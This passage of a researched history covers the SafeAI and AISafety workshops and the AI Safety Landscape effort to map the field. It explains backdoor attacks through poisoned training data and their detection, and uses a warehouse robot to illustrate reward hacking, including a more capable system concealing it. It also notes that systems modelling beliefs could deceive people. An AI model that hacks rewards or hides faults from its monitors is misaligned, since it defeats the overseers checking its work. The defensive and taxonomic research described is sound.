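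| SafeAI edition | Engineering | Alignment | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| 2023 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 28 |

Some of these decisions are debatable. A 2023 paper on safe reinforcement learning counts as engineering because its title is about training an agent to stay safe, not what safety should mean. Someone else might put it under alignment, which would bring that year's alignment total to three, including the mixed paper. The mixed paper, by Saaduddin Mahmud, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein, is about using explanations to verify and learn rewards. It applies an engineering method to an alignment problem, which is the kind of work the organizers had been asking for since 2019.

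Alignment papers were a minority in all three years, and their share was smallest in 2023. Under the same rule, four of the 12 full papers in 2019 were about alignment, and a fifth, a survey of safety-relevant AI characteristics, covered both fields. Four of 13 full papers were about alignment in 2021 and two of 17 in 2023, including one mixed paper. The committee lost some of its long-term-risk members over the same period, but that may not explain the decline, because a workshop can only choose from the papers it receives, and the titles of rejected papers are unknown.

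Even the engineering column overstates how much the two traditions met. Nine of its 26 papers in 2023 deal with attacks or poisoned training data, while only four have the word "assurance" in the title. Research on attacks is a large branch of machine learning that owes little to the people who certify trains. Much of SafeAI's program came from this third group, the people who research attacks.

The grouping of the papers also affected who debated whom. All four full alignment papers in 2021 were in one session, "Safe Autonomous Agents", so objections from engineers were likely to come only from the discussant or the audience. At AISafety that summer, long-term risk was mostly a topic for posters. Roman Yampolskiy had one on the uncontrollability of AI, and another, with James Miller, Olle Häggström and Stuart Armstrong, on chess as a testing ground for AI systems that only answer questions.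 The last full session was on certification, with papers on aviation standards and on criteria for acceptable risk. In 2024, none of the eight AISafety papers had a title about alignment.

### Backdoors and side effects

Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM Research won the Best Paper Award at the first SafeAI for "Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering", according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's announcement, *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants through the training data. Suppose someone adds photographs of pedestrians with yellow stickers on their coats to the training data for a car's pedestrian detector, and labels them all as empty road. The trained detector works normally until a person wearing such a sticker appears. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss the fault, because the test photographs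 contain no stickers.

To find the fault by activation clustering, an engineer takes all the training samples that share a label, such as "empty road", runs them through the trained network and records the activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. A clustering algorithm then sorts the samples into two groups by how similar their activations are. The network gives real empty roads and stickered pedestrians the same label but reaches it in different ways, so the poisoned photographs tend to form their own group. A person can look through that group and remove them.

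This fills a gap left by Ashmore and Hill's boxes at WAISE, which use only the data and work poorly on photographs. But it still needs the training data, which a company that buys a finished network may not have. At SafeAI 2023, Khondoker Murad Hossain and Tim Oates presented a method that searches for backdoors in a network's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

Negative side effects were the alignment topic that came up most often. At SafeAI 2021 they were the subject of a full paper, an invited talk and a poster. The full paper, by David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans, is on the difficulties of impact regularizers, which are penalties for changing the surroundings. To stop the car from brushing past pedestrians, a designer could add such a penalty to its reward for a trip of *t* seconds with *c* collisions:

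R = −*t* − 1000*c* − λ*d*,

where *d* is the number of people the car passes at less than a metre. If slowing down for a pedestrian costs four seconds, the close pass pays off only while λ is below 4. At λ = 5 training favours slowing down.

But this protects only against harms the designer has thought of. An impact regularizer is meant to cover the others too, so *d* becomes a measure of every change the car makes to its surroundings. That measure is hard to get right. Carrying someone across town changes a great deal, so if λ is too high, the best policy is to stay parked. The designer also has to decide what to compare the changed surroundings with.

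The poster, by John Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported experiments on side effects and other indicators of an agent's behaviour. They used SafeLife, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules, as in John Conway's Game of Life. An agent earns reward for a task such as building a pattern of cells, and may destroy other patterns in the process. Because the world is simulated, a researcher can run it again without the agent and count the difference as the side effect. This makes an alignment problem measurable, and a safety engineer would want such a measurement before setting any limit. Researchers cannot rerun a real street without the car, so getting from SafeLife to a requirement for a vehicle would take much more work.

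### Two panels in Washington

SafeAI 2023 had two panels, which show how separate the two sides of the workshop still were. Russell and Nitzberg were on the panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment with Song-Chun Zhu, who was affiliated with two universities in Beijing and with BIGAI, the city's institute for general AI. The second panel was on Confiance.ai, a program to make AI trustworthy enough for industrial use. The panelists were Fateh Kaakai of Thales, Souhaiel Khalfaoui of the car-parts maker Valeo and Augustin Lemesle of CEA.

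Nobody sat on both panels, though an exchange between them would have been useful. Kaakai could have asked Russell what an alignment researcher would accept as evidence, and Russell could have asked whether Confiance.ai's methods depend on a fixed specification. The rule that brought outsiders into the paper sessions did not apply to the panels, because Pedroza and colleagues let each panel set its own format.

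Confiance.ai also appeared more regularly. The SafeAI organizers gave it a special session in 2022 and described it as Europe's largest initiative to develop a software platform for trustworthy AI engineering. One of the two AISafety keynotes in 2024 was about Confiance.ai, and the other was about certifying AI in aviation. The connection came at least partly through the organizers. Khalfaoui was one of Pedroza's co-authors on the SafeAI 2023 paper about assessing trustworthiness, and Pedroza had worked at CEA LIST.

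### Where the two series stand

In August 2023 AISafety merged its program with that of Safe RL, another IJCAI workshop, which covered safe reinforcement learning. According to Safe RL's *AI Safety* page, the two committees had agreed that a merger would make the program more compelling. They shared a schedule, but each kept its own deadlines and criteria for accepting papers. Safe RL's authors gained the option of publishing on CEUR-WS. The joint proceedings, Pedroza, Huang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023*, have five sessions, including one called "Safe RL" and another that combines reinforcement learning with robustness and attacks.

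For 2024 the organizers again announced a particular focus on reinforcement learning, but none of the eight accepted papers has the term in its title. Two of the papers were about a newer area, the safety of generative AI. One was on detecting text unlike a language model's training data, and the other was on how prompts affect the detection of AI-written text. The meeting, held in Jeju in August, is the latest known edition of AISafety.

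SafeAI ended earlier. AAAI's schedule for February 2024 doesn't include it or any other workshop with "safety" in its name. In March 2026, the SafeAI website still had the 2023 submissions page. No organizer is known to have announced that either series had ended or explained why. A shortage of papers is unlikely to be the reason for SafeAI, which received 48 submissions in 2023, its second-highest total.

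AI safety returned to AAAI on 3 March 2025 with a workshop outside the SafeAI series, called Datasets and Evaluators for AI Safety. Peter Mattson, the president of the benchmarking organization MLCommons, spoke there about standard safety benchmarks, and participants also discussed governance. SafeAI's organizers had asked in every call how to evaluate AI systems by their risks.

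## The AI Safety Landscape: an attempt at a shared map of the field

In 2019 the organizers of AISafety started an initiative called the AI Safety Landscape to help researchers and engineers agree on what the field's terms mean, what its subfields are and where it has gaps. In a set of slides titled *AI Safety Landscape*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that AI safety had only recently been recognized as a field of its own, and that without more agreement on terminology, people from different disciplines would struggle to work out which theories and technical solutions already existed and which were missing.

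The word "assurance", for example, has different meanings within the field. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, using "assurance" to mean understanding and controlling a system while it operates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* borrows the term from systems engineering, and its glossary defines it as the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, from specification to verification. The glossary uses "control" for monitoring a running system and correcting it. An engineer who asks a machine learning researcher for assurance of a delivery robot might therefore get only a monitoring tool.

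The organizers planned to begin with a series of workshop reports outlining the field's subfields, needs, challenges, practices and gaps. The reports would cover only generally accepted knowledge that applied to most AI safety problems. They might eventually become a body of knowledge, the kind of formal reference some professions use to set out what a practitioner should know.

### The meetings in Macao and New York

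The first meeting filled the second day of AISafety in Macao, on 12 August 2019. According to the AISafety call, invited speakers would give a short pitch on each "dimension" of the landscape, panels would follow, and anyone could submit a position paper. John McDermid was due to speak as director of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019* page. The organizers hoped to reach a preliminary agreement on the scope of the field and a simple set of top-level categories.

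The second meeting was at Bloomberg's offices in New York on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI. The participants now wanted something more ambitious, an online, interactive knowledge base that readers could rearrange to suit their situation, with different entry points for different users and a way to translate between terminologies. It might be organized around questions, and it might help prepare for technical standards. They had not decided whether it should be a wiki.

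They had in mind researchers, engineers in industry, regulators, policy-makers, journalists and laypeople, but still had to determine what value the landscape would have for each group. This was a weak point, because a regulator looking for the rules on warehouse robots and a doctoral student looking for an open problem need different things, and a resource for both takes a lot of upkeep. The participants discussed upkeep, including a working group, moderation and incentives to contribute. People from more than a dozen organizations committed some effort. Espinoza and colleagues named three likely main contributors: the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, the DEEL research project on dependable and explainable learning, and McDermid's program at York.

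### The draft categories and a warehouse robot

The New York participants also went through a draft of the top-level categories. Judging by their comments, the draft had headings for foundations, runtime monitoring and the process of engineering a system, and it put ethics under a heading with other properties. Someone asked about interaction between machines, which suggests the draft covered only human-machine interaction.

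The clearest objection was that policy and governance were missing. Participants were less sure where to put ethics, and considered giving it its own category or widening the existing one to cover any property that makes a system trustworthy. They asked whether to split foundations into two parts, one for theory and one for context and risk assessment. They also asked whether to add design and implementation, and whether runtime monitoring belonged under a broader heading for system architecture.

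An example shows why they found this difficult. Suppose a warehouse robot in training gets one point each time the scanner at the packing station reads a parcel's label. Fetching and delivering a parcel takes a minute, so the robot can earn 60 points an hour by doing its job. Waving one parcel back and forth in front of the scanner earns a point every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. Training will favour the waving, which is a form of reward hacking.

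The explanation of why a measurable reward drifts from the designers' aim belongs under foundations. A check that compares the number of scans with the number of parcels on the truck belongs under runtime monitoring. The review that the reward should have had before training belongs under process, and a scanner that ignores repeated labels belongs under design. A warehouse engineer who looked under only one of these headings would miss most of the remedies. Splitting foundations would add to the overlap, because one half would contain the theory of reward hacking and the other would contain the estimate of how much damage it could do in this warehouse.

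The interactive knowledge base would have eased the problem of topics that fit more than one category, since an entry on reward hacking could have several labels. The choice of top-level categories would then matter much less than the quality of the entries, yet the organizers planned to revise the categories before they had any entries to sort.

### Whether the map should include AGI

In New York the participants also discussed whether artificial general intelligence belonged in the landscape. They noted, in favour of including it, that many of its safety issues, such as value alignment and explainability, have counterparts in present-day systems. The warehouse robot example supports this point, because a far more capable system could have the same fault and hide it better, for instance by varying the labels so that the count looks plausible. A map without AGI would have to stop covering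 reward hacking at some arbitrary level of ability.

The case against including AGI was that it was still hypothetical. Some of its safety issues differ from those of present systems and would not appear until someone built more powerful ones, so they might be less relevant to engineers and regulators in the near term. The organizers also wanted generally accepted knowledge, which counted against AGI because little about it was generally accepted.

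Two of the organizers, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, were already leading a project to map AGI's risks systematically according to how general a system is, described on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*. *AI Safety Landscape* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a two-page paper with the same title as the slides, has a subtitle that runs from short-term engineering of specific systems to long-term AGI.

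The argument about relevance depended on timing, and it is weaker now that general-purpose AI systems plan and carry out long tasks with little human oversight. Safety engineers have begun to study these systems. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on the engineering of critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, to examine the safety frameworks for frontier AI, the most capable models. Bloomfield and Rushby presented it at a conference of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, so the subject had reached both groups that the New York participants had thought might not need it.

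Part of the argument still holds, because a problem can be relevant to engineers before they can do much about it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that use large general-purpose models, recommends ordering the steps towards certification by what engineers can assure, regardless of what the models can do. It would rely first on independently checkable evidence and limits on physical behaviour, and leave direct verification of the models, a more ambitious goal, until later. An independent speed limiter for the warehouse robot follows this approach: it keeps the robot from hitting anyone hard, whatever the robot has learned to pursue, but doesn't stop it from scanning the same parcel all day.

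### The maps that already existed

In their slides, the organizers listed three related initiatives they hoped to coordinate with. The participants in New York asked whether they could build on existing taxonomies or had to start from scratch. One difficulty was that the existing taxonomies classify different things.

DeepMind's researchers sorted problems into three kinds. Specification means ensuring that a system's behaviour matches its operator's true intentions, robustness means that the system stays within safe limits when conditions change, and assurance has the narrow sense described above. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a workshop built on the same three areas. Specification covered reward hacking, side effects, preference learning and fairness. Robustness covered adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness and safe exploration (learning by trial and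 error without dangerous trials). The warehouse robot's fault has one obvious place in this scheme, which is an advantage over the Landscape draft. But a safety engineer would be surprised to find verification under robustness, since verification applies to every requirement a system has.

Engineers at York organized their Body of Knowledge by stages of work. It has four areas: defining the required behaviour, implementing a system that provides it, understanding and controlling deviations from it, and gaining approval to operate. The University of York's *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020) counts 67 topics within them. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge* page, the machine learning guidance covers whether the training data and learning process are sufficient and whether the learned model passes verification. An engineer could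 work through the scheme as a checklist, starting with the scanner reward under required behaviour. It suits a machine with a definite job and someone to approve it, so much of what the AGI side wanted to include did not fit well.

The Future of Life Institute's map is a web of research topics drawn from AI safety research agendas and from papers on machine learning, robustness and beneficence (making AI do good). According to the *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape* page, readers can click on any topic for a discussion of it, or point at an orange line between two topics to read how they are connected. Overlap between topics was a nuisance in the Landscape draft, but it is useful here because the links show it. A wider companion map, the *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, adds ethics and governance, the two subjects the New York participants had the most trouble with.

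The Landscape draft mixed different kinds of headings. Ethics is a kind of concern, runtime monitoring is a function of a system, and process is a way of working, so almost any real problem would fall under several headings.

### Sorting by the features of a system

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and two colleagues, had tried a different approach at the first SafeAI. It sorted the features of AI systems, because most earlier work had tied each safety problem to one kind of system, usually an agent trained by reward. The four researchers, two of whom were organizers, wanted developers to see which design choices might avoid a problem altogether.

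The first half of the survey covers ten features already known or strongly suspected to matter, in three groups:

- **Internal features:** whether people can interpret the system's goals and behaviour, whether it runs for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself.
- **Effects of the environment on the system:** whether it adapts to feedback, whether it can alter its own code or reward, whether it can change its input and output channels, and whether an operator can intervene.
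- **Effects of the system on the environment:** whether it has a body or other physical means of acting, and whether people rely on it to prevent harm.

The second half is more exploratory and covers eight types of features that could turn out to matter: interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement. Under anticipation, for example, the survey describes five levels, from systems with no model of the world to systems that can model their own minds. A system that models people's beliefs may cooperate with them more safely, but it may also deceive them better. Under modification, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that a change just before release can void all earlier validation.

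This map also has overlaps, since reward hacking appears under motivation while its usual cause, a mismatch between a system's internal goal and its task, appears under achievement. But it locates the warehouse fault more precisely than DeepMind's map does, because the survey distinguishes the goal inside the system, the external measure of its performance and what people ultimately want. In the warehouse, these could be scans, parcels loaded onto the right truck, and customers receiving what they ordered. A manager could sensibly measure performance by counting parcels on trucks and still have a robot that had learned to collect scans. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues objected that DeepMind's term "design specification" hides this gap because it covers both the internal goal and the external measure.

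They offered the survey as a complement to DeepMind's taxonomy, since almost all the features bear on specification, robustness and assurance. One could draw a grid with system features down the side and kinds of problems across the top. The row for long operation without a reset, for instance, would include a robustness problem, because the warehouse may change after training, and an assurance problem, because someone has to notice when the robot's behaviour drifts. Such a grid would have suited the Landscape better than a single list of categories. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), a conference paper they wrote with Jess Whittlestone, took the work in this direction by mapping AI artefacts and techniques to safety issues.

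### CLAIS and the missing outputs

Few of the Landscape's planned outputs are known to have appeared.

| Planned output | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reports on the meetings | Slides summarizing the New York meeting; no known fuller report |
| Second version of the categories | No known copy |
| Specification document on governance, funding, form and categories, due about April 2020 | No known copy |
| Meeting at IJCAI in Japan, July 2020 | The conference moved to January 2021; no known record of a Landscape meeting there |
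| Online knowledge base | CLAIS adopted the aim in 2021; no known working version |

The 2019 proceedings edited by Espinoza and colleagues have four sessions of papers, none on the Landscape. Hernández-Orallo's two-page paper did appear, at a conference on dependable systems in the summer of 2020. Both workshops still invited position papers on the Landscape in their 2020 calls, according to EasyChair's *SafeAI 2020* and *AISafety 2020* pages. The call for SafeAI 2023, on SafeAI's website *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, no longer included that option.

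The plan for a knowledge base continued under a formal body, the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS), with Mallah as executive director. A directory entry, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), describes a consensus-based, interactive online resource whose subareas were to cover terminology, technologies, research gaps, resources, the people and groups working in the field, and connections with other disciplines. This is close to what the participants had sketched in New York.

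CLAIS now appears to be dormant. The directory still marks it as active, but nobody has updated the entry since October 2021. In its biography of Mallah, the Future of Life Institute uses the past tense for his time as executive director, "in 2021", and the present tense for his work on SafeAI and AISafety. CLAIS has no known publications or meetings after that year, and no known announcement that it has closed.

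The pandemic is probably part of the explanation. The organizers had planned to do most of the work in open, face-to-face meetings at the two workshops, and these became impossible within weeks of the New York meeting. But York published its first practical guidance in April 2020, about when the Landscape's specification document was due. York had staff and a single institution in charge, and its engineers did not need agreement from alignment researchers before they wrote an entry. Researchers at MIT, who also run their project from one institution, have since built open databases of AI risks and a shared taxonomy of ways to reduce them, which they update regularly.
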